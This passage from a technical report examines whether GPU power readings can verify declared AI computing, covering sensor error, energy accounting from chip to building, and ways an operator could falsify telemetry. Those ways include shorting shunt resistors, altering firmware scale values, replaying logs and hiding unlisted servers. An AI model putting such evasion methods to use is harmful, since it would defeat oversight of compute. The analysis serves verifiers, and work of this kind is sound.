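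The gaps between measurements remain a problem for recognising patterns. Software that polls an A100 once a second, the rate Rahman and Tajdari used, collects one 25-millisecond average each time, so the log covers 2.5 per cent of the running time. If the program has phases shorter than a second, the order of their power levels in the log may bear little relation to the order in which they happened.

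### The energy counter

On Volta and newer GPUs, including the A100, NVML reports a running total of the energy the GPU has used. A verifier can read this counter at the start and end of a month and subtract, so the result doesn't depend on how often anyone polled the GPU. The counter would avoid the timing problem altogether if the hardware added up power continuously, but NVIDIA's documentation doesn't explain how the GPU calculates the total. It also gives no accuracy figure for the counter.

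Researchers nonetheless rely on the counter. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, used it to monitor 208 H100s in a working cluster for four weeks, sampling once a minute. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers it to the power reading because a one-second average blurs the short bursts of work in which a language model answers a request. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) calls the counter "exact for the purpose", which may be true of its timing. But the counter probably draws on the same shunt resistors as the power reading, and if so, it will have the same percentage error in watts.

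The NVIDIA forum thread *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor* suggests a larger error. A user compared the energy counter with the power reading on an idle RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card. At 32 watts, the card should have used 160 joules every five seconds, but the counter rose by only 70 to 100. A second user described the same behaviour. Neither had an external meter, so the counter may have been right and the power reading wrong. This evidence is thin and comes from idle workstation cards, but it gives a verifier reason to want a proper test of the counter on data-centre GPUs.

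Even finding out whether a card has the energy counter can be hard. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* reports that the list of fields in nvidia-smi indicated no energy counter on server versions of Blackwell, NVIDIA's successor to Hopper, but that a direct call to NVML returned one.

### Checks with other meters and other chips

More recent tests confirm that NVIDIA's power readings are slow. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source meter, built from less than €100 of components, that takes 20,000 readings a second. During a two-second test load on an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation card, the meter showed power jump to 95 watts, climb to about 120 as the chip's clock sped up, and dip briefly between blocks of work. NVML's instant reading followed the general level reasonably well but missed the dips. The researchers judged NVML's one-second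 average suitable only for coarse energy estimates and "completely inadequate" for measuring a single short program.

On an AMD W7700, another workstation card, the built-in readings closely matched the meter's, including a spike to the 150-watt limit and the drop after it. This does not show that all AMD sensors are fast. In *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026) ran square-wave loads on two AMD accelerators used in supercomputers. They tested 512 MI250Xs, the model used in the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States, and 480 MI300As, which combine a main processor and a GPU.

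With one second of work followed by one second of rest, the MI250X's power reading never reached the true level in either half of the cycle. The firmware averages so heavily that a full change from idle to maximum takes a few seconds to appear. The MI300A's reading needs about half a second. AMD's energy counters are much faster, with a new value every millisecond. McDaniel and colleagues therefore calculated power from the counter instead, as the difference between two readings divided by the time between them:

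P ≈ (E₂ − E₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

This showed changes in power as sharp edges, where the averaged reading showed slow curves. But the software had to collect 24 readings from each server, which slowed it down, and on the MI250X it began to miss changes shorter than about 4 milliseconds.

The servers also have power sensors on their circuit boards, outside the accelerators. On Frontier, the power that McDaniel and colleagues calculated from the accelerators' counters was consistently about 9 per cent lower than these sensors' readings. They expected a gap of 5 to 10 per cent, because the outside sensors measure power before a large reduction in voltage and the accelerators' own sensors measure it afterwards, when some has been lost as heat. But tests during development had confirmed Frontier's outside sensors only to within 5 per cent, so some of the gap could be sensor error.

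NVIDIA's and AMD's power readings are hard to compare because their sensors are in different positions. On the NVIDIA card that Yang and colleagues took apart, the shunt resistors come before the regulators that reduce the voltage, so the readings include most of the power lost in those regulators. On AMD's MI250X, a reading of 500 watts corresponds to about 550 watts at the outside sensor. A verifier who used the same formula to convert watts into operations for both companies' chips would introduce an error larger than the resistors' 5 per cent tolerance.

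Reading power sensors can also lower or raise a server's power use. For the poster *Accuracy Analysis of Power Sensors in Compute Servers*, a team at RWTH Aachen University connected a server with an A100 and three older NVIDIA cards to a laboratory power analyser accurate to 0.07 per cent. They reported that the server's power use fell when they began reading the GPU's sensor, because the GPU lowered its clock speed. The readings from the server's management controller agreed with the analyser, but came at most once a minute, so they could show a change in power up to a minute late. They would be good enough for checking a day's energy use but useless for recognising a program.

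NVIDIA's newer accelerators and those made outside the United States seem to have been tested less. No one appears to have published a comparison of the built-in sensor with an external meter for a Blackwell data-centre module or a Huawei accelerator. Results from older chips are a poor guide to newer ones, because the averaging window changed between the A100 and the GH200, and even between drivers on the same card. A verifier would need to repeat the square-wave test on each new model and after each major driver update.

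### Errors across thousands of accelerators

Whether a 5 per cent error in each sensor matters to a verifier who wants the total for a whole data centre depends on how the errors are related. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs and each draws 700 watts, for a true total of 7 megawatts. If each sensor has its own random error, as likely to be high as low, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, or 35 watts, some readings will be too high and others too low, and the errors will largely cancel. The standard deviation of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number:

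√10,000 × 35 W = 3,500 W

That is 0.05 per cent of the total, or the power draw of five GPUs. Now suppose instead that every sensor reads 5 per cent low. All the errors point the same way and none cancel:

10,000 × 35 W = 350,000 W

The reported total is 6.65 megawatts, and the unreported 350 kilowatts could run 500 GPUs at full power. Adding more GPUs would make the independent error a smaller fraction of the total, but the shared error would stay at 5 per cent.

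Real sensors probably have both kinds. If every sensor has the same shared error s and an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in the total for N sensors is roughly

N × s ± √N × σ

If each sensor has an independent error of 5 per cent and all the sensors share an error of only 1 per cent, or 7 watts, the shared error adds up to 70 kilowatts across 10,000 accelerators, 20 times the total independent error. For a large site, the verifier therefore needs to know the sensors' average error much more than how widely their errors vary.

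Yang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, which suggests that much of the error is independent, but they warn that errors across a large number of GPUs might not average out. Their 20 or so cards were various models from several makers, whereas a data centre may buy thousands of identical accelerators with resistors from the same production batch. In their energy tests, the RTX 3090 and the A100 both read about 5 per cent low. Two cards are too few to establish a shared error, but if a whole fleet read low by that much, it would match the second calculation. The 9 per cent gap on Frontier is more clearly shared, because it comes largely from where AMD places the sensor in every accelerator.

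Timing errors are more likely to cancel out across many GPUs. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work in step, so their power rises and falls together. If each sensor's measurement window starts at a random point, some sensors will measure high power and others low power, and the average across the site will be close to the true value. An operator who started all the machines at the same moment might align the windows and weaken this effect.

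A verifier could estimate the shared error by testing a random sample of cards. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the average error of 100 cards would be uncertain by 5 / √100, or 0.5 per cent. Correcting all 10,000 readings by that average would reduce the uncertainty in the total to about 35 kilowatts, the draw of 50 GPUs. But any error in the reference meter would carry over to every corrected reading. If that meter read 2 per cent low, the corrected total would be 140 kilowatts too low, enough to run 200 GPUs.

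## How much of a system's energy use does the sensor cover?

When an H100 server trains a model, the sensors on its GPUs usually measure between half and three-quarters of the power the server draws. The rest runs the main processors, memory, fans and network hardware, or is lost as heat in the power supplies. The building also uses electricity for cooling. To compare GPU readings with an electricity meter, a verifier has to know how much each of these adds and whether the log includes every accelerator on the site.

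### The board and the module

NVIDIA's basic power reading includes the power used by the GPU's memory, so a verifier who added the separate memory reading to it would count that power twice.

The board reading leaves out the power used by the connections between the server's components, according to *HPC HW POWER MONITORING*, a guide to measuring power on supercomputers. In an eight-GPU server, these presumably include the switch chips that carry traffic between GPUs.

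Modules that combine a processor and a GPU have a wider boundary. For Grace Hopper modules such as the GH200, whose main processor is called Grace, the guide gives two sums:

module = Grace side + GPU

Grace side = processor cores + input/output circuits + memory

The GPU's figure is often the module's reading minus the Grace side's, so it carries the errors of both. If a module draws 800 watts, of which the Grace side draws 200, and each reading is accurate to 5 per cent, the module's reading could be 40 watts too high and the Grace side's 10 watts too low. The GPU's figure would then be 650 watts instead of 600, an error of more than 8 per cent.

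Software can record the power use of a system's parts separately. *Preliminary Study on Fine-Grained Power and Energy Measurements on Grace Hopper GH200* describes an open-source toolkit that logs power for the processor, the GPU and the input/output circuits every 50 milliseconds.

### The server

Besides GPUs, an AI server contains main processors, storage, network cards and fans. To find the GPUs' share of its power, a verifier needs simultaneous readings from the GPUs and the whole server. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports both for two servers with eight H100s each. Fans cooled one server. In the other, liquid cooled the GPUs and main processors, and a smaller set of fans cooled the rest. The researchers ran the same eight training programs on each server, taking the GPUs' power from monitoring software and the server's total from its management controller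 every 20 seconds. The table shows results for three of the programs.

| Program | Cooling | Eight GPUs | Whole server | GPUs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, a language model | Air | 3,844 W | 6,440 W | 60% |
| | Liquid | 3,671 W | 5,344 W | 69% |
| Training Vita-CLIP, a video model | Air | 4,529 W | 7,375 W | 61% |
| | Liquid | 4,295 W | 5,867 W | 73% |
| Training EVL, a smaller video model | Air | 2,351 W | 4,444 W | 53% |
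| | Liquid | 2,320 W | 4,053 W | 57% |

The GPUs' share of a server's power depends on the program as well as the server. EVL kept the GPUs only about 60 per cent busy, so they drew less power and the other parts made up more of the total. You therefore can't use a fixed share to convert a server's total power into GPU power.

Much of the difference between the two servers probably comes from the fans. While fine-tuning Qwen, the air-cooled server used 2,596 watts outside its GPUs, 923 more than the liquid-cooled server's 1,673. The main processors also differed, but their power ratings were only 80 watts apart. The estimate is rough, because with X-CLIP, another video model, the liquid-cooled server used slightly more power outside its GPUs than the air-cooled one.

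An earlier study, *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024), measured a similar server's power from outside, at the power distribution unit (the strip of outlets in the rack that feeds the server). IEEE Access published it in 2025 as *Single-Node Power Demand During AI Training*. The server, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle and a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a version of the language model Llama 2. It drew 7.97 kilowatts in a stress test of the GPUs alone and 8.43 kilowatts when the main processors and memory were stressed as well.

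The study didn't break these totals down by component, but the GPUs' power limit gives a rough bound on their share. Eight H100s at 700 watts each draw 5.6 kilowatts, so at least 2.3 of the 7.92 kilowatts, or 29 per cent, must have gone to other parts. The server's total draw stayed well below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts.

Some of a server's power is hard to assign to any component, even with a laboratory meter. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated ZES Zimmer LMG450 power analyser to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. They subtracted the GPU readings and the Intel processors' readings for themselves and the memory from the measured total. This left 783 watts when the server was idle and 941 watts when the processors and memory were under heavy load, so a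 verifier could not treat the remainder as a constant.

To test nvidia-smi with this set-up, the researchers trained 500 image-recognition networks, one after another, on one of the four GPUs. To isolate that GPU's power in the meter's total, they subtracted the processor and memory readings and a fixed 811 watts for everything else. They got the 811-watt figure by having the server calculate large prime numbers. The energy reported by nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter's over a whole training run, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.64 over single passes through the training data.

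Missing readings caused most of the disagreement. The software requested ten readings a second, but it collected ten or fewer in total in 39 per cent of the passes, even though these passes lasted 11.8 seconds on average. When the researchers called NVML directly, the correlation for single passes rose to 0.99. A log can therefore have large gaps even when the sensor works properly, so a verifier should count the readings as well as add them up.

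Kocher and colleagues also found that nvidia-smi reported less energy than the meter, by a median of 8.3 watt-hours, when the median training run used 67 watt-hours. Sensor error may not explain all of that gap, because the 811 watts allowed for the other parts was a lower bound. The GPU was drawing only 146 to 305 watts, so if the other parts used 30 watts more than the researchers allowed, that alone would make the GPU appear to use 10 to 20 per cent more than it did.

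Code Carbon, a widely used tool for estimating the energy use of programs, came within 10.3 per cent of the meter's total for this server, partly because its errors happened to offset each other. It assumes that memory draws 3 watts per 8 gigabytes, which came to 750 watts, but the memory drew only 12 watts. This overestimate made up for most of what the tool ignores, including fans and power losses. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the estimates for individual components are accurate.

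### Servers that measure more of their parts

Some supercomputers have sensors on more components, so the power use of the parts can be compared with that of the whole server. IBM's POWER9 processors contain an On-Chip Controller, a small embedded computer that takes separate power readings for the processor, its memory, the GPUs attached to it and the whole server. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (Tröpgen, Bielert and Ilsche, 2023) tested the controller on a server with two of these processors and six NVIDIA V100s. The tests varied the load on the processors and memory and left the GPUs idle.

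The sum of the processor, memory and GPU readings differed from the controller's total by an average of 25.5 watts, or 3.8 per cent. Tröpgen and colleagues couldn't find the cause but suspected that components without their own sensors were responsible. The controller's total was within 0.2 per cent of the management controller's, but both figures may come from the same sensors.

That total excludes losses in the power supplies, which convert the building's alternating current to direct current. The researchers compared the total with the power entering the supplies and calculated an efficiency of only 77 per cent, so almost a quarter of the electricity became heat before it reached any component. They attributed the low efficiency to the light load. The server was using less than 900 watts, and each of its two supplies could deliver 2,200 watts. The server would probably waste a smaller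 share when its GPUs were busy.

HDEEM, a system that the supercomputer maker Bull (now Atos) builds into its machines, measures the power used by a whole blade, a slim server that slides into a shared frame. *HPC HW POWER MONITORING* gives HDEEM's error as ±2 per cent. HDEEM takes 1,000 readings a second for the blade and 100 a second for the processors, the memory and, on some models, the network card. The guide lists no HDEEM reading for GPUs, so on a blade with accelerators a verifier would combine the blade's total with readings from NVML. The difference between the two would still include processors, fans and losses, but HDEEM's component readings would account for part of it.

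### The rack, the network and the building

A rack meter can include or leave out the cooling, depending on which outlets it covers. At Brookhaven, a water-cooled door on the back of each rack removes the heat. The door gets its electricity from a different distribution unit than the server does, so a reading from the server's unit leaves out the door's electricity use, which a reading for the whole rack would include.

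In larger systems such as NVIDIA's DGX GB200, the servers in a rack draw on shared power shelves. These racks power and cool their chips differently from single H100 servers, so the shares of energy use measured on those servers may not apply.

Training on many servers also requires switches and cables to link them. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analysed training runs on up to 64 servers with eight H100s each, and divided the network's power equally among the servers. In the largest run, which trained a version of GPT-3, each server averaged 7.67 kilowatts, including its share of the network's power. The paper's figures don't show how much of that the network used.

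For the building, engineers use a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used by the building ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

Google reports a PUE of about 1.1 for its own sites, which means that cooling, power distribution and other overhead add about 10 per cent to what the computing equipment uses. Kocher and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.58 for 2020. At that level, overhead adds 58 per cent and accounts for 37 per cent of the building's electricity.

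Power usage effectiveness (PUE) counts the fans inside a server as computing equipment, because the server's own supply powers them, and counts pumps and chillers outside the server as overhead. Switching from air to liquid cooling therefore moves some cooling energy from computing equipment to overhead. The GPUs' share of the server's power then rises even if the chips do the same work.

Google has published a breakdown that runs from the accelerators to the building. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy Google used to answer text prompts to its Gemini assistant. The median prompt took 0.24 watt-hours. Active accelerators used 58 per cent of this, their host processors and memory 25 per cent, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 10 per cent and building overhead 8 per cent. (The figures add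 up to 101 because of rounding.)

The researchers took these measurements at the power supplies of the trays that hold the accelerators and the host processors. The chips' own sensors would probably cover somewhat less than 58 per cent, since the trays contain other parts too. Elsworth and colleagues left out the data-centre network, whose energy use they considered negligible for a text prompt. It may not be negligible in training, where servers exchange data constantly.

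A narrower method, similar to those in earlier studies, mainly counts active accelerators and gave 0.10 watt-hours per prompt, less than half of Google's full figure. A verifier who compared one company's narrow figure with another's full one could mistake the difference in method for a difference in computation.

### An energy balance from the GPUs to the building

The air-cooled server in *Cooling Matters* serves as an example for a full energy balance. The study did not measure the building's cooling, so the last step uses Google's PUE of 1.1. The figure for the fans is estimated from the difference between the air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers.

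| Step | Power added | Running total | GPUs' share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, from their own sensors | 3,844 W | 3,844 W | 100% |
| Extra fan power for air cooling (estimate) | 923 W | 4,767 W | 81% |
| Rest of the server | 1,673 W | 6,440 W | 60% |
| Building overhead at a PUE of 1.1 | 644 W | 7,084 W | 54% |

At the 2020 industry average of 1.58, the overhead would be 3,735 watts and the GPUs would use only 38 per cent of the building's supply.

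The 1,673 watts used by the rest of the server is unexplained, because no measurement divides it among the main processors, memory, storage, network cards, remaining fans and conversion losses. It makes up 24 per cent of the power drawn from the building's supply and could run two more H100s at full power. The main processors' own readings would explain part of it, but several hundred watts would probably remain unexplained, as they did on the server with the LMG450. These figures also exclude the switches between servers.

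On the air-cooled server, the power used outside the GPUs varied with the program, from 2,093 watts with EVL to 2,846 with Vita-CLIP. That difference is slightly greater than the power of one H100, so a verifier could not measure the non-GPU power once and subtract the same figure from then on. Among the five language models it varied much less, from 2,477 to 2,638 watts. A verifier who knows what kind of program is running can therefore predict the server's total more closely, but would have to rely on the operator's declaration of what is running or check it in some other way.

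### Accelerators missing from the log

Suppose a site declares 1,000 of these air-cooled servers, all fine-tuning Qwen. Their 8,000 GPUs report 3.84 megawatts, and the building should draw about 7.08. The operator then installs another 20 servers, with 160 GPUs, without connecting them to the log. The declared GPUs still accurately report 3.84 megawatts, but the building's total rises by 142 kilowatts to about 7.23 megawatts.

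To notice this, the verifier needs a meter for the whole building, covering every grid connection, generator and battery. But the building's total can't show how many accelerators are inside. The extra 142 kilowatts could come from 20 unlisted servers, from heavier work on the listed ones or from the cooling. If hot weather raised the PUE from 1.10 to 1.12, overhead would increase by 129 kilowatts, almost as much as the unlisted servers add. Separate meters for the computing equipment and the cooling would show which had increased, as long as the verifier could confirm that no servers were on the cooling circuits.

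The verifier also needs an inventory, a list of every accelerator with its serial number and location, to work out how much power the site should be using. The manufacturer's ratings are a poor basis for that calculation. Latif and colleagues measured a server rated at 10.2 kilowatts at Brookhaven, and their highest reading was 8.48 kilowatts. If the verifier expected 1,000 such servers to draw their rated power, the operator could run about 200 undeclared ones without exceeding the expected total, even with every server drawing 8.48 kilowatts. Newkirk and colleagues found errors of 27 to 37 per cent in estimates based on rated power. Their own model, which predicts a server's power from the number of operations in the training run, had an average error of 11.4 per cent.

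Readings from each server's management controller would help, because the verifier could subtract the listed servers' measured totals instead of predicting them. The remainder would be the power used by the network, storage and any unlisted machines. But if every server's reading were 2 per cent low, the error HDEEM allows, the listed total would be 129 kilowatts too low, and the verifier might suspect 20 hidden servers at a site that has none. If the readings were 2 per cent high, 20 hidden servers could go unnoticed.

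An inventory is also the only protection against accelerators that are switched off during an inspection period. An idle H100 server still draws about 2 kilowatts, which a building meter might register if there were enough of them, but a server without power draws nothing, so someone has to look for it. The inventory shouldn't come only from the operator, who could leave accelerators off both the list and the log. Manufacturers' sales records and physical inspections could provide a check.

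The log can have gaps even for accelerators on the list. In a 30-day month, 8,000 GPUs run for 5.76 million GPU-hours. A log that is 99 per cent complete misses 57,600 of these hours, which is equivalent to leaving out 80 GPUs for the whole month. NVIDIA's cumulative energy counter can show how much energy a GPU used during a gap if nobody reloaded the driver.

Even a complete inventory and an accurate building meter cover only one site. To rule out servers in an undeclared building, a verifier would have to trace accelerators from the factory to their owners or search for the building.

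## Can firmware or physical changes falsify the readings?

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe power use as a data source that is "difficult to falsify without physical modifications". Whether that is true of an accelerator's own readings depends on what takes the measurement. If it were true, a verifier could concentrate on finding altered boards.

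The claim comes from a list of data that a separate, tamper-protected processor could collect about an accelerator. The same passage mentions a prototype that measures power externally, and the claim is reasonable for a separate sensor. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded a GPU's current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable. Software can't change what the coil measures without changing how much current the GPU draws, so an operator would have to interfere with the coil or the wiring to falsify the readings.

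An accelerator's built-in reading is easier to falsify, because firmware calculates it and software passes it on. Petrie and Aarne themselves warn that readings from a server's management module may be easier to spoof. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with administrator rights on the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. They give this as the reason for their experiments but don't test it, so the firmware and software steps are worth checking separately.

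### The path from the sensor to the verifier

A false power record can take four forms. In a scaled record, every reading is wrong by the same factor k:

reported P(t) = k × true P(t)

In a delayed record, the readings are accurate but arrive late by a time d, so power use appears in the wrong minute or hour:

reported P(t) = true P(t − d)

A replayed record presents old readings as new ones, so it can leave out any amount of the energy the chip used, whereas a delayed record eventually includes all of it. The operator can also omit readings, which leaves gaps in the record at the times they want to hide.

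Which of these an operator could produce depends on which link it controls.

| Link | Who controls it | What protects it | What a false value would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors and current monitor | The operator, who has the board | Locks and seals, if someone has fitted them | Scaled |
| Accelerator firmware | The manufacturer | Signature checks | Scaled, delayed or blurred by noise |
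| Driver and monitoring library | The operator, as the server's administrator | Very little on an ordinary server | Any of the four |
| Management controller | The server maker writes its firmware, and the operator holds the main account | Passwords and signature checks | Any of the four |
| Log and connection to the verifier | The operator | Encryption, which keeps out third parties but not the operator | Replayed or missing |

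### The resistors

Physical tampering can falsify the readings at the first link. In the "shunt mod" that Yang and colleagues mention, hobbyists short-circuit their cards' shunt resistors. Some of the current then bypasses the resistor, so the monitor chip measures a lower voltage. If a fifth of the current bypasses it, a card drawing 700 watts reports 560.

The readings still rise and fall at the right times, so a verifier checking only the pattern would see nothing wrong. The firmware also uses the false reading to enforce the card's power limit. With a limit of 700 watts, this card could draw 875 watts before the firmware slowed it down. It might then run hotter or faster than its reported power suggests, but this is a weak clue because cooling varies between servers. Checking the firmware's signature would not detect the change, because the firmware is working correctly with a false voltage.

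The main obstacle for the operator is having to alter each board. At 140 watts a board, hiding the power of 1,000 GPUs would mean altering 5,000. If an inspector examines n boards at random and a fraction f have been altered, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5,000 boards in a cluster of 10,000 are altered, an inspector who examines ten has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one altered board. If 500 are altered, the inspector would have to examine about 60 for a 95 per cent chance, but those 500 boards would hide the power of just 100 GPUs.

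This assumes that an inspector can recognise an altered board. O'Gara and colleagues call protections "tamper-evident" when they let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but don't prevent it. Petrie and Aarne think such protection is enough for verification, because an operator could hardly tamper with many devices unnoticed. But according to Monfared and colleagues, current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident mechanism for monitoring their use, so someone would have to add seals or enclosures.

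The labour might not stop a determined operator either. O'Gara and colleagues cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. A business that can rebuild cards in bulk could probably alter their resistors too.

### A false scale in a motherboard's settings

A single wrong number in firmware can cause the same kind of error. In 2020 the developers of HWiNFO, a program that monitors PC hardware, accused motherboard makers of misreporting power to AMD's Ryzen processors. These are desktop processors rather than AI accelerators, but they also rely on other parts of the board for a current measurement.

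A contributor to the program's forum explained how this works: The Stilt, in *Explaining the AMD Ryzen "Power Reporting Deviation" -metric in HWiNFO*. A controller on the motherboard measures the current and sends the processor a whole number, n, between 0 and 255. The processor converts it to amperes using a reference value that the motherboard maker has stored in the board's firmware. In effect,

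current = (n ÷ 255) × reference current

The maker is supposed to find the right reference value by calibration. If the maker stores half that value, the processor calculates its power as half the true figure and can draw up to twice its limit. The processor then runs faster in reviews but also produces more heat.

The Stilt demonstrated the effect on an MSI motherboard that lets users change the setting. The processor had a power limit of 142 watts and ran the same test program each time. The third column is based on The Stilt's assumption that 300 amperes was the correct value.

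| Reference current | Power the processor calculated | Implied true power | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 A | 141 W | 141 W | 73 °C |
| 225 A | 125 W | 167 W | 80 °C |
| 150 A | 92 W | 183 W | 79 °C |

From the first row to the last, reported power fell by 35 per cent while true power rose by about 30 per cent. A verifier who saw only the reported figures would conclude that the processor was doing less work.

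The Stilt claimed that at least two of the largest motherboard makers were doing this deliberately, although AMD had asked them to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Tested* checked three motherboards with a separate meter on the processor's power connectors. On an ASRock board with the firmware supplied to reviewers, the processor reported about 60 watts under load while the meter averaged about 165. Normal losses in the board's voltage regulators are 10 to 15 per cent, too small to explain the gap. With later firmware, the board reported 142 watts when the meter showed up to 160, a gap about the size those losses would produce.

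The tests supported only part of the accusation. The MSI board's early firmware seemed to report too much power rather than too little. HWiNFO's measure also exaggerated some errors. The Stilt had counted MSI's normal setting of 280 amperes as a 7 per cent understatement, but the testers thought 280 more realistic than 300. At 300 amperes, the reported power almost matched the meter's reading, which would mean that the voltage regulators lost almost no power. At 280, the meter showed more power than the processor reported, as expected with normal losses. The testers could not say whether ASRock's original setting was an honest mistake. AMD said in June 2020 that it was looking into the reports and did not expect a material effect on the processors' lifespan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ryzen Burnout?* (2020).

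The ASRock board reported little more than a third of the true power until a firmware update corrected it. The error arose before the processor calculated the power, so even a perfectly secure processor would have produced a false figure. An accelerator's firmware must likewise contain a value that converts voltage into watts. An operator who could change that value could scale the readings of thousands of accelerators without opening a server.

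### Signed firmware and secure boot

Manufacturers try to prevent such changes with digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each firmware file with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one character of the file makes the signature invalid. A device with secure boot checks the signature every time it starts and refuses to run firmware that fails. Ansari, citing RAND, reports that the H100 has secure boot and keys fused into the chip at manufacture.

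A signature alone would not stop an operator from installing old signed firmware with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne describe a remedy called rollback protection, in which the device keeps a version number in secure memory and accepts only firmware with a higher one.

These checks make it much harder for an operator to rewrite an accelerator's power calculation, but they may not cover every component involved. An accelerator typically has several parts with their own firmware, some of them from other manufacturers. The consumer card that Yang and colleagues dismantled had a small microcontroller from another company, Holtek, beside its current monitor. Secure boot on the main chip does not show that the firmware of such a part is also protected.

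The signature check can also fail. Petrie and Aarne note that briefly disturbing a chip's supply voltage during the check can make the chip accept unauthorised firmware. Designers can defend against this by having the chip repeat important steps and compare the results. The attack requires physical access, which fits the claim that falsifying power readings takes a physical modification, but the attacker would use that access to install false firmware and could leave the sensor untouched.

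Other failures come from mistakes in the code that does the checking. In January 2025, security researchers disclosed a way to bypass the firmware check on management controllers in servers from Supermicro, one of the largest server makers. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) recounts that the company issued a fix, but researchers at the security firm Binarly bypassed it and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Another flaw followed in January 2026, in the controller of a single motherboard model. *CVE-2025-12007* (GCVE, 2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, states that an attacker could install a specially crafted firmware image on the controller. The entry lists a fixed version and no known attacks.

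These flaws show that a signature check can fail to work as intended for years, and that the first repair may not be enough. None of them was in a GPU's firmware, so they aren't evidence that anyone can replace the firmware of an H100. A verifier should still find out which firmware version each device runs and whether researchers have found a way around its checks.

Firmware with a valid signature can also contain errors that an attacker exploits while it is running. Secure boot would not catch this because it checks the firmware only before it starts. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and has access to everything in the GPU. An attacker who gained control of it in this way could presumably change any reading that passes through it.

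NVIDIA appears to have formally verified the security code on these processors, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. Formal verification is stronger evidence than ordinary testing, but a proof that the processor accepts only authorised code would not prove that the power calculation is right.

A stolen signing key would defeat the check. A thief could sign firmware that reported 80 per cent of the true power, and every device that trusted the key, possibly a whole product line, would accept it. The manufacturer could stop using the key once it learned of the theft, but devices already in use would need a secure way to reject it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a related danger at the level of a single device, where an attacker copies the device's private key and uses it to report false information.

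### The manufacturer's power to change a reading

Even if no one steals the key, its owner can change what the readings mean. Intel did so openly after PLATYPUS, an attack that used a processor's energy readings to infer secret data. A chip's energy use varies slightly with the data it processes, so an attacker who can read its energy counter may be able to work out encryption keys. Intel first published its advisory on the problem, *2020.2 IPU* (2020), on 10 November 2020.

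Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes how the company responded by changing the processor's microcode, a form of firmware, to filter the energy readings whenever SGX was switched on. SGX is a feature that protects sensitive programs inside a sealed area of the processor. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another, so an attacker could tell the two apart. After filtering, the counter might show anything from 165 to 185 joules for either.

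The first version of the filter replaced the measured energy with an estimate based on how active the chip was. Over one second, the result could differ from the unfiltered value by up to 50 per cent, and Intel could not guarantee an exact figure. In 2021 Intel switched to adding random noise, which reduced the typical difference to less than 2 per cent over one second and between 5 and 15 per cent over a tenth of a second. In 2024 it revised the filter again for server processors, making the size of the noise depend on the chip's power use.

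Random noise would largely cancel out over a month, so the first filter would be a bigger problem for a verifier adding up energy, because its error could stay in one direction for as long as a program ran. The noise in the later versions could also be a serious problem for a verifier trying to recognise a program by rapid changes in its power.

All of these changes reached users as authentic Intel microcode, and programs went on reading the same counters. The processor still used the unfiltered energy value to control its own power. Intel's processors can therefore use one value internally and give software another while the firmware's signature remains valid.

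Intel had a good reason for the change and published an explanation, but a manufacturer under pressure from its government might make a change without either. Monfared and colleagues note that the firmware on current GPUs is closed-source, so outsiders can't easily check how it calculates a reading. They can compare readings before and after an update, as researchers did when NVIDIA's drivers changed their averaging windows. But firmware could calculate readings normally during a test and differently at other times, so a short comparison can't rule out falsification.

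Petrie and Aarne would limit the manufacturer's power by having FlexHEG's separate processor do the monitoring. The processor's design would be open source, and it would accept updates only if enough of the parties named in advance approved them. That would stop a manufacturer or a single government from silently changing the monitoring code. It would not make the accelerator's own power reading more trustworthy unless the separate processor took its own measurement.

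### The driver and the operating system

An operator that owns a server administers its driver and monitoring library, and can replace the monitoring program with one that reports different numbers. The claim that power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes is therefore weakest here. Petrie and Aarne likewise note that users can easily modify or replace software in general, unlike signed firmware.

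A program under the operator's control could scale or drop readings, but replaying readings from an earlier period might be the most convincing. A recording of a week of declared work would have realistic noise and the right relationship between power, temperature and clock speed. Comparing these readings with each other wouldn't reveal the fraud, because the operator could replay them all together. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several independent sources so that an attacker has to falsify every one, but readings that pass through the same driver aren't independent in this sense.

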